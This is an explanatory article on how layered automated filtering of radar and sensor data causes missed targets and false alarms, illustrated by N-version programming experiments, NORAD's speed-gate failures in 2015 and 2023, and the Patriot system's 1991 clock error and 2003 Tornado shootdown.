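# Layered automated filtering of sensor data for human operators, and how it fails

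## What automated layers do between a sensor and an operator

Layered automated filtering runs sensor data through several pieces of software in sequence before a person looks at any of it. Radar operators, air traffic controllers, airline pilots and intelligence analysts all work with data processed this way. Each automated step that changes, labels, ranks or removes data is a layer, and several layers, each working on the output of the one before, form a stack. A layer that withholds some data from every later step is a filter. A filter that passes only data within set limits, such as a range of speeds or positions, is a gate.

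A stack can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real object or event by not reporting it, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting something that is not there or is really something else. Loosening a filter usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and tightening it does the reverse. An operator can see a false alarm on the screen and question it, but a miss leaves the screen looking the same as if the object had never existed.

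### Why the data needs filtering

A surveillance radar sends out hundreds or thousands of pulses a second and records the echoes. Most come from the ground, sea, rain and birds, and engineers call these echoes clutter. An operator would need about eleven and a half days of continuous work to review a million echoes at one second each.

Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, attributes the push towards automation to sensors that collect more data than ever, rising demand for surveillance, and pressure to do the work with fewer people. Kahl, Hebel and Arens (2025), in *Efficient representation of 3D spatial data for defense-related applications*, find that raw data from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is often too bulky or too unstructured for immediate tactical use. Their pipeline collects the data, then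 fuses it (combines data from several sensors into one picture or decision) and removes outliers in the process. The fused data is still too large to search or draw efficiently, so another step condenses it further.

A laser pulse that stops at a wall also shows that the space between the scanner and the wall is empty. The usual record of a scan, a point cloud, keeps only the places where pulses stopped, so anyone who works from it alone cannot tell space that the scanner found empty from space that it never scanned.

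### One radar return, step by step

Suppose a small aircraft flies into range and a pulse bounces off it. The echo has six steps to get through.

Detection comes first. The radar divides its field of view into cells of distance and direction and measures the power in each. Noise puts some power into every cell, so the software compares each measurement with a threshold. It commonly sets the threshold from the average power in the neighbouring cells, which keeps the rate of false alarms roughly steady as the weather changes. The software discards everything below the threshold, including weak echoes from small or distant objects. It can also discard the echo of an aircraft flying close to a strong reflector, because the reflector raises the threshold. The output is a list of detections, each with a distance, a bearing and perhaps a speed.

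Radar software removes clutter, such as echoes from hillsides, mainly by speed. A moving object shifts the frequency of its echo (the Doppler effect), so the software discards echoes whose shift corresponds to a speed near zero or outside a chosen range. The shift depends only on motion towards or away from the antenna, so the software can treat an aircraft flying across the beam as stationary and discard its echo until it turns.

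The tracker then links detections from successive sweeps into a track, the system's running record of one object. It predicts the object's next position from the last few and accepts a detection that falls within a set area around the prediction, called the gate. To avoid starting a track on every stray blip, a tracker may wait for, for example, three detections in five sweeps, so an object detected only once or twice never becomes a track. If an aircraft turns harder than the prediction allows, it falls outside the gate, and the tracker drops its track or attaches it to something else. Where several radars or ships share a picture, the software also performs track correlation, which determines whether reports from different sensors or ships concern the same object. Errors in correlation make the shared picture show two aircraft as one, or one aircraft as two.

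Identification attaches a label such as friendly, hostile or unknown. The main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder to establish that it is friendly. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since civil aircraft and friendly aircraft with broken transponders may not reply either. Without a reply, the software falls back on speed, height and route. Uncertainty tends to be lost at this step, because a judgement that was 70% likely to be right is shown with the same coloured symbol as one that was 99% likely. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, warn that a component that cannot convey the uncertainty in its output causes difficulties for every decision downstream.

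Ranking orders the tracks by apparent urgency, using their speed, heading and label. It need not delete anything, but a busy operator may never reach the bottom of the list. The display is the last layer, and it draws a symbol and a few numbers for each track. Operators can usually add their own filter by hiding whole categories or altitude bands.

Larwood and colleagues point out that some arrangements of components damp a failure as it passes through and others amplify it. Their example is an indicator that shows green above 50% and red below, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50%. If the next component switches only after a clear change, it removes the flicker, but a second unstable component may make it worse. In the radar stack, the tracker damps a single false detection because one is not enough to start a track. The ranking and the display amplify a wrong label because both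 build on it.

### The person at the end of the stack

These steps relieve the operator of different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model that is now standard in the study of human operators. It sorts the functions a machine can take over into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Detection and clutter removal belong to the first stage, and tracking and identification belong to the second. Ranking is close to the third, because putting a contact at the top of a list partly recommends acting on it. The fourth begins when the machine fires the interceptor or moves the aircraft's controls. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work, and can create new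 demands for coordination. For example, an operator who used to search for echoes now supervises the software that searches for them, and needs to know how it is set.

Two terms recur in every case that follows. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. An alert, well-trained operator can have poor situational awareness because an automated layer removed the relevant object an hour earlier. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described the wider problem as misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Workload and the reliability of the automation both affect how well people monitor. Later sections cover experiments that measured automation bias in operators.

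Operators can check a system's output only against other evidence, which a filter may have removed. Design standards only partly help. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's guidance on human factors, calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and to report any failure or degradation. But a speed gate that discards data on a real aircraft because the aircraft is flying too slowly is working as configured, so there is no failure of that kind to report.

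### The arithmetic of a stack

Designers add layers to remove clutter, but each layer also loses some real targets. In a worked example, ten real targets and 1,000,000 clutter returns enter a stack of four layers. Each layer passes 95% of the targets that reach it and 10% of the clutter. These rates are invented for round numbers (measurements of real losses by layer come later). The example assumes for now that the layers err independently, so clutter that gets past one layer is no more likely than other clutter to get past the next.

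| After layer | Targets left | Clutter left | Real share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 9.5 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1,000 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |

On average, about 8.1 targets and 100 false contacts reach the operator. That is far fewer than the original million returns, but more than nine in ten contacts are still false. Nothing on the screen shows that the automated layers also removed 1.9 targets.

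The obvious way to reduce the 100 false contacts is to add another layer. A fifth would leave 10 false contacts and 7.7 targets, and a sixth would leave one false contact and 7.4 targets. After six layers, 88% of what the operator sees would be real, but the layers would have removed more than a quarter of the aircraft. Each added layer makes the system seem better to the operator, who can't see the growing number of missed aircraft and so would stop checking for them.

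The layers' errors may not be independent. A common-cause error is one fault or misleading input that makes several layers wrong together. In the extreme case, the same clutter gets through all four layers. The first layer removes 90% of the clutter and the other three remove nothing further, leaving 100,000 false contacts. Each layer would still show its 10% pass rate if tested on its own.

Much less overlap than that still does damage. Some clutter might be certain to pass all four layers, perhaps because it comes from a wind farm whose turning blades resemble aircraft at every step. If this is true of one clutter return in a thousand, and the layers filter the rest independently while each still passes 10% of clutter overall, about 1,100 false contacts reach the screen instead of 100. The share of contacts that are real then falls from 7.5% to 0.7%.

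Misses follow the opposite rule, because a target must pass every layer to reach the operator. If all four layers miss the same 5% of targets, 9.5 of every ten get through on average, compared with 8.1 if each layer misses 5% independently. The benefit is limited because the missed targets are then always of the same kind, and an adversary who learns which kind can build it.

### Do separate programs fail separately?

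The best-known test of independence comes from a related problem in software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a million. Engineers had already used weaker forms of the idea. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system when they disagreed.

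In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that processed simulated radar echoes. The program had to check up to 100 points against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Before admission, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random cases, so that the screening would not remove the same shared faults from all of them. The 27 programs then ran on a million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values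 differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times in the million. If the programs failed independently, these individual rates would determine how often two or more failed on the same case. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that no version fails on a given case is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ). Subtracting that, and the chance that exactly one fails, from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail together. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, puts this at about 127 cases in a million for the 1986 programs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence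 at their chosen significance level. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Copying is a poor explanation for the common faults, because those Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That oversight made one version fail 37 times and another 231 times, and the second version failed in all 37 cases where the first did. Roughly half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that testing may catch individual mistakes but leave shared ones. The second possibility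 is more worrying for a stack of automated layers, because the errors that survive into service would be the correlated ones.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their result. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and every program solved the same problem. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than theory predicts, not that it does not work. Proponents of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours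 would take more than 100,000 years of running to appear once.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment forty years later with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, models from several makers and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 shared failures in a million cases, but there were 429. Most came from two of the fifteen conditions, where many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the required smallest circle containing them.

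Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times, which is also the number of shared failures within each of the three languages. Voting apparently removed the rare, severe faults of individual programs but not the mistake that programs had in common.

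Neither experiment tested layers in series. The programs all received the same correct input and voted on it, whereas each layer in a stack receives the previous layer's output. Independence is harder to achieve in a stack because an early error becomes input to the later layers.

### What processing cannot add

Software that processes sensor data, however well designed, cannot add information about the world that the data lacked. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If *X* is the state of the world, *Y* the raw sensor data, and *Z* anything that software computes from *Y* alone, then I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*), where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same limit applies at every layer, which can only preserve or lose the information it receives. A tracker cannot recover a weak echo that the detection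 step has dropped, though it may guess the aircraft's position from earlier sweeps. Some radars therefore carry weak returns forward and add them up over several sweeps before applying a threshold, which takes considerable computation.

Filtered data can still serve operators better than raw data. The inequality concerns what an ideal reader with unlimited time could extract, whereas an operator may have only thirty seconds. A list of 108 contacts contains less information than a million returns, but it is far more useful to someone who has to act on it. The inequality also does not cover a layer that adds evidence from outside the first radar's data, such as an IFF reply, a flight plan or a second radar.

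### Relevance and context

Someone still has to decide which data can safely be removed. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (2002), Woods, Patterson and Roth argued that nobody can decide this once and for all, because whether a piece of data matters depends on context. For example, an operator watching for bombers can ignore a slow contact that an operator watching for small drones needs to see. Designers write a filter's rules before the situation arises, so a fixed filter will sometimes remove data that matters. They concluded that organisation has to come before selection. Designers should arrange the data so that the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in the work stand out, and let people select from it.

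The argument for filtering is that unfiltered data overwhelms people. If only one contact in 100,000 on a display is real, the operator is about as unlikely to find it as if it had been deleted. Arranging the returns skilfully helps, but a million returns are hard to arrange, and sometimes the operator has no time to look. Schaffner notes that defences against missile and rocket barrages run in highly automated modes because a human decision before each shot would come too late. A partial compromise is to dim or shrink doubtful contacts instead of deleting them, which keeps the evidence on the screen but takes up some of the operator's attention.

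Schaffner also suggests a way to tell where the objection applies, which is to compare how much understanding an operation yields with how much data it takes. "Is there a vehicle at this location?" is a narrow question that a few measurements can answer, and he counts radar detection among the tasks of this kind, which suit automation. "What is going on at this location?" is open-ended, and video from a drone, at perhaps thirty frames a second, may never be enough to answer it. His 2016 claim that machines could not cope with open-ended questions is out of date, but the distinction is still useful. In radar, the narrow question works because the designers have assumed a good deal about what will be in the air. If different objects start to appear, those assumptions fail while the filter keeps running as before, and the operators who would have to notice the change are looking at its output.

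## Radar speed filters and the objects NORAD did not see, 2015 to 2023

The simplest layer in a radar stack is a single threshold, such as a velocity gate, which filters objects by speed. Two incidents drew public attention to the velocity gates of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. In 2015 a man flew a small aircraft to the US Capitol without NORAD noticing, and in 2023 fighters shot down three objects that were probably harmless balloons.

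### How a velocity gate works

A radar measures speed from the Doppler shift. If an object approaches at speed *v* and the radar transmits at wavelength λ, the echo comes back higher in frequency by 2*v*/λ. The factor of 2 appears because the motion shortens both the outward and the return path. A long-range surveillance radar might use a wavelength of 23 centimetres, which is a frequency of 1.3 billion hertz. An aircraft approaching it at 25 knots (13 metres a second) would raise the frequency of the echo by about 112 hertz.

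One pulse is too short to reveal such a small change, so the radar compares the echoes of successive pulses. At 300 pulses a second, the aircraft moves 4.3 centimetres between pulses, which shortens the round trip by 8.6 centimetres. That is more than a third of a wavelength, so each echo returns at a measurably different point in the wave's cycle. The echo from a hillside returns at the same point every time, so the radar can cancel it by subtracting each echo from the next.

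This subtraction does not remove birds, rain and cars, because they move. Many birds fly at 20 to 40 knots, rain drifts with the wind, and motorway traffic runs at 55 knots or more. The software needs a minimum speed to remove them, but this also removes any aircraft flying more slowly. Those can include ultralights, which US rules limit to 55 knots, and balloons, which drift with the wind like rain. *NORAD's Surveillance Capabilities and Responsiveness Are Sound* (Venable, 2024), a paper for the Heritage Foundation think tank, gives the speed range of the radars covering the lower 48 states as 25 to 3,000 knots. Venable adds that operators can set, adjust or remove the velocity gates at their consoles.

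Moving the gate trades misses against false alarms. Suppose a radar picks up 10,000 clutter returns with an average speed of 25 knots and ten slow aircraft with an average of 50. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 knots. (These numbers are invented.)

| Minimum speed | Slow aircraft shown | Slow aircraft missed | Clutter shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 knots | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
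| 60 knots | 2.0 | 8.0 | 18 |
| 50 knots | 5.0 | 5.0 | 190 |
| 40 knots | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1,100 |
| 30 knots | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3,400 |

Lowering the speed gate from 60 knots to 50 reveals three more aircraft but adds nearly 60 false contacts for each one. Lowering it from 40 knots to 30 adds about 1,500 false contacts for each extra aircraft. No setting fully separates aircraft from false contacts, because their speeds overlap. To show more aircraft without more false contacts, the system needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a transponder reply.

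### The gyrocopter at the Capitol

On 15 April 2015 Doug Hughes, a postal worker from Florida, took off from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, in a gyrocopter, a very light aircraft with an unpowered rotor. He was carrying letters to Congress about campaign finance. He crossed about 30 miles of restricted airspace monitored by a network of radars and cameras, and landed on the Capitol's west lawn at about 1:23 p.m.

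Admiral William Gortney, then NORAD's commander, testified two weeks later at a hearing of the House Oversight Committee (2015). Asked why nobody had stopped Hughes, he said NORAD was "working against physics" because its system could track objects only down to a certain size and speed. He also said that NORAD "did not have a detection". But his written testimony, *Statement of Admiral William E. Gortney, United States Navy* (Gortney, 2015), reported that several sensors had detected the gyrocopter, whose flight fell below the threshold that separates aircraft from weather, terrain and birds. The most likely way to reconcile the two statements is that the sensors received the echoes and a later layer filtered them out, so the system as a whole reported nothing.

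Michael Huerta, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described a similar loss of data in civilian air traffic control. An aircraft without a transponder appears to controllers as a small dot, and the FAA filters out most such dots because controllers could not work with them all on screen. The FAA also sends its unfiltered radar feed to the military, which applies its own filters. This should have given the government a second chance to notice Hughes, but both organisations had set their filters to treat small, slow returns as clutter, which led to a common-cause error.

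FAA analysts found the flight afterwards in the unfiltered data. They knew where Hughes had taken off, roughly when, and where he had landed, so they could search for a slow dot that fitted, which was far easier than picking it out live. Daly (2015) puts the length of its path at about 70 miles in *FAA chief*, an Associated Press report. The dot appeared only intermittently, and Huerta thought it resembled weather more than an aircraft.

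The operators on duty had no such clues, and their screens did not show what the software had discarded. Lifting the gate would have brought back the birds and the traffic along with him. Even a spot check of the discarded data might have falsely reassured them. In the example above, a 60-knot gate discards about 9,980 clutter returns and eight aircraft, so a random sample of 100 discards would have a 92% chance of containing no aircraft.

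The warnings came from outside the radar system. A journalist at the *Tampa Bay Times* emailed the Capitol Police at 12:59 p.m. to ask about the flight, but did not give its date or time. At about 1:20 a Park Police officer saw the gyrocopter near the Lincoln Memorial, roughly 100 feet up. The FAA received its first call at 1:24, after Hughes had landed. Popular Science's *NORAD Tests System For Tracking Gyrocopters* reports that NORAD ran an exercise the following month to help calibrate its equipment.

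### The balloons NORAD learned about later

On 28 January 2023, NORAD's radars in Alaska detected a Chinese surveillance balloon. It drifted across Canada and the United States before an F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The balloon was up to 200 feet tall and carried a payload about the size of a regional jet.

At a briefing on 6 February 2023, reporters asked General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, about four earlier balloons that had approached or crossed the United States. VanHerck said, "We did not detect those threats," and called the failure a "domain awareness gap". Intelligence agencies had worked out from other sources that the balloons had been there, and told NORAD afterwards. *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023) reproduces the Pentagon's transcript of the briefing.

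Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap* quotes Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asking why NORAD had detected this balloon and not the others. Venable answers that intelligence agencies had warned NORAD the day before, so its operators knew where to look. His paper defends NORAD in order to blame the Biden administration for letting the balloon cross the country, which is a reason for caution about his account. Still, NORAD detected this balloon before changing its gates, so the old settings can't have made every such balloon undetectable, at least to operators expecting one.

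NORAD loosened some of its radars' speed gates after the January 2023 balloon. At a briefing on 12 February, VanHerck said that radars filter by speed to remove slow clutter, and that NORAD had adjusted some gates to see smaller objects better (reproduced in Erickson, 2023, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). A reporter asked why nobody had changed the gates the previous August, when the administration briefed Congress on Chinese balloons. VanHerck replied that NORAD had not seen a need until the January balloon showed how slowly such objects moved. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, added that the August briefings had probably gone through intelligence channels.

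So some officials knew about slow, high-altitude intruders months before anyone revised a filter setting designed for faster ones. NORAD's deputy commander told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the command had previously tuned its sensors for long-range aircraft and worked on detecting cruise missiles. He warned that lowering the filter risked more false contacts from birds and windblown dust.

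### Three shootdowns in three days

In the days after the balloon's destruction, NORAD faced three new objects. FlightGlobal reports that F-22s shot down one off Alaska on 10 February and another over Canada's Yukon on 11 February, and that an F-16 shot down the third over Lake Huron on 12 February. John Kirby, a National Security Council spokesman, said the first two were at about 40,000 feet and the third at about 20,000 (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator*, 2023). Officials saw no sign that any of the objects was manoeuvring or transmitting, but they judged them a hazard to airliners and could not rule out surveillance.

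At the same briefing, Kirby said that NORAD was probably finding more objects partly because it was now looking for them. The radar layer had worked, since each contact was a real object, but NORAD lacked a way to identify them. An F-22 is poorly suited to examining a balloon, because the pilot flies past at hundreds of miles an hour and has only a moment to look at something small and nearly stationary.

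President Biden said on 16 February that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Task & Purpose's *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD's warning system* (2023) reports that searchers recovered no debris from any of them, so the assessment remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the radar detections were correct and became false alarms only when officials treated the objects as possible threats.

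### How much the gates explain

The gates were only part of what changed in 2023, though most accounts focus on them. Kirby said that NORAD had adjusted both the filters and the "gains", meaning how strongly the receiver amplifies weak echoes. A higher gain can reveal a small object at any speed. VanHerck also credited heightened alertness, and Dalton said only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the extra detections. VanHerck gave no count of tracks before and after the changes, which would have helped to separate these effects.

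Radar can also miss an object because it is small. The power of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object with one ten-thousandth of an airliner's radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly it reflects radar) is detectable at only a tenth of the range. This made the Lake Huron object hard to track even after the gates had changed. NORAD first picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the border on 11 February and sent F-15s to look. They arrived near dusk, without the data link that could have sent them the ground radar's picture, and found nothing. The radar operators then lost the track too. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, and VanHerck thought it was probably the same object.

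Limited radar coverage is a third cause, and it affects low aircraft most. Radar waves travel roughly in straight lines, so the ground and the curve of the Earth hide distant objects near the surface. For an antenna 100 feet up, the horizon is about 25 nautical miles for an aircraft at 100 feet and about 260 for one at 40,000 feet. Hughes may have dropped out of view repeatedly for this reason. A lower gate would have kept more of his echoes, but perhaps still too few to form a steady track.

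Balloons fly high enough to avoid most of that problem, but there are also gaps between radars. The North Warning System, the chain of radars across the Arctic coast, dates from 1986 to 1992. Venable notes that after the Cold War NORAD gave up the two lines of radars further south in Canada, which made it harder to track anything that had passed the coast. The United States and Canada plan to watch the northern approaches with over-the-horizon radars, which have a much longer range.

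The causes are hardest to separate for the four earlier balloons. VanHerck said on 12 February that NORAD had reconstructed high-altitude balloons after the fact, but he didn't say whether it had used stored radar data or intelligence. If it used stored radar data, the radars had received the echoes and something downstream had discarded them. If it relied on intelligence, the radars may never have received a usable echo.

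### A dozen balloons a week

NORAD has since changed how it handles doubtful returns, as well as how many it lets through. Steven Armstrong, a senior NORAD official, described the old practice in Task & Purpose's *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*. Staff checked a contact's speed and track quality, meaning how consistent the detections were. They dismissed contacts that had very low track quality and appeared alongside weather or migrating birds. So some slow objects passed the automated filters, but staff then discarded them using much the same assumptions as the software. Staff now investigate the raw returns more fully before deciding.

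NORAD staff also check websites where hobbyists post their balloons' positions, which they had never done before February 2023. The websites provide evidence that radar can't. One late April, staff matched an unknown track to a hobby balloon listed online and contacted the owner, who confirmed the launch, and no fighter took off. Avoiding a shootdown saves considerable money, since small hobby balloons cost between $12 and $200 and the missile that destroyed the Yukon object cost about $400,000. But the method works only when owners publish their balloons' positions, which an intruder has no reason to do.

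Armstrong said NORAD now detects about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week. Before 2023, he said, it knew such balloons existed but had no idea how many there were. It still cannot say how many small balloons are over North America at any time, so nobody can work out what share it misses.

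## The Patriot air-defence system in 1991 and 2003

In 2023 NORAD had time to send fighters to look at a doubtful contact. The crew of a Patriot battery, the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, may have a minute or less. Patriot therefore relies more on software, which in one mode can fire the interceptor without an order. On 25 February 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In the spring of 2003 the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and also reported a missile that did not exist, and the resulting shots killed three airmen.

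### How the range gate works

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station for the operators and eight launchers, and about six batteries make up a battalion. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that the Army designed the system for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. The designers expected batteries to stay only a few hours at each site so that the enemy could not find them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

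Patriot's radar starts by searching without a gate, and the software processes echoes from the whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, it predicts where that object should be at the next look. In simplified form:

*next position = last position + velocity × (time of next look − time of last detection)*

Patriot's software centres its range gate, a tracking gate that covers a limited stretch of the beam, on the predicted position. An object inside the gate confirms that the first detection was a Scud. The software then keeps tracking it in the same way, and the battery can fire once the missile is in range. If the gate is empty, the first detection stays unconfirmed, so when the gate is in the wrong place, the software treats a real Scud like a stray echo.

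### How a rounding error moved the gate

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To use the count in a prediction, the software had to convert it to seconds, in effect by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary expansion, 0.000110011001100…, never ends, and Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had only 24 bits to store it.

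GAO's figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is about 0.0999999046. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the clock had lost 0.343 seconds. The gate shifts by that error multiplied by the target's speed.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
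| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50% or more. Measurements from Israel showed a 20% shift after eight hours. If that 20% was 55 metres, the gate was about 275 metres long, and a shift of half that length would put the Scud at its edge. A battery would reach that point after about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the gate had shifted five times that far.

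The distances in the table imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second). At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which would still put the target far outside the gate.

The prediction depends on the interval between two times, and a slow clock makes both wrong by almost the same amount, so the error should have nearly cancelled. For an error of a third of a second to affect the gate, the software must have combined a time that carried the error with one that carried much less of it or none. GAO does not discuss this, though its staff checked the Army's explanation against the program's code.

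### Two weeks' warning at Dhahran

The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli measurements on 11 February 1991. Israeli commanders had collected them by connecting data recorders to their batteries. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. American units therefore could not check the filter's accuracy in the field.

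The office wrote a correction quickly, and the Army released it on 16 February. But officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time, and nobody used the Israeli figures to calculate when the gate would lose its target. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. It also told them that new software was on its way.

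Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud approached on 25 February, so its crew had last restarted it on about the day of that message, or earlier. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that another 97 were wounded. The corrected software arrived the next day, ten days after its release. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

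The crew probably had nothing on their display to question. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, an internet post relaying an Aviation Week article, reports that the system did not display the Scud, even though the crew had received word of it by voice and data link. This second-hand account attributes the failure to the missile's unusual speed rather than the clock, but a blank display is also consistent with GAO's explanation. Ordinary testing would have missed the clock fault too, because the error disappeared at every restart and then grew by only seven metres an hour. The Army ran an endurance test after the war.

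### What Patriot faced in 2003

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks automatic firing suited Safeguard, which would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but not Patriot, which covers lower and more crowded airspace.

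The Army initially told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. This changed with the Scud threat, because the steps of a missile engagement are too fast and complex for a person to carry out. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco report in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic, operator-monitored mode in both Gulf wars. According to Hawley, the Army had more confidence in that mode after the first war than the evidence justified.

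For the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the same airspace, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

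### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado that was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The early layers worked: the radar detected a real object and the software tracked it. The classification layer then mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The programmed description of such missiles was very broad, covering the many types available worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's flight path matched it when the aircraft began its descent. The operators, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

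Their one obvious check was to query the aircraft's IFF transponder, and they got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some failures of this kind produced no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted mode, Mode 4, had passed a ground crew test before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission.

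The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the software already used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics for identifying hostile missiles. When the operators saw the missile symbol and also noted the missing reply, they were partly counting the same fact twice. This was a common-cause error, since one broken transponder had affected both the software's label and the operators' check on it.

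Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It is doubtful that the codes would have saved the Tornado, since a power failure might have disabled every mode at once.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. As a result, they did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed, and that the poor connection might explain why they had not received the Mode 1 codes.

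The board found that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming for them, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms.

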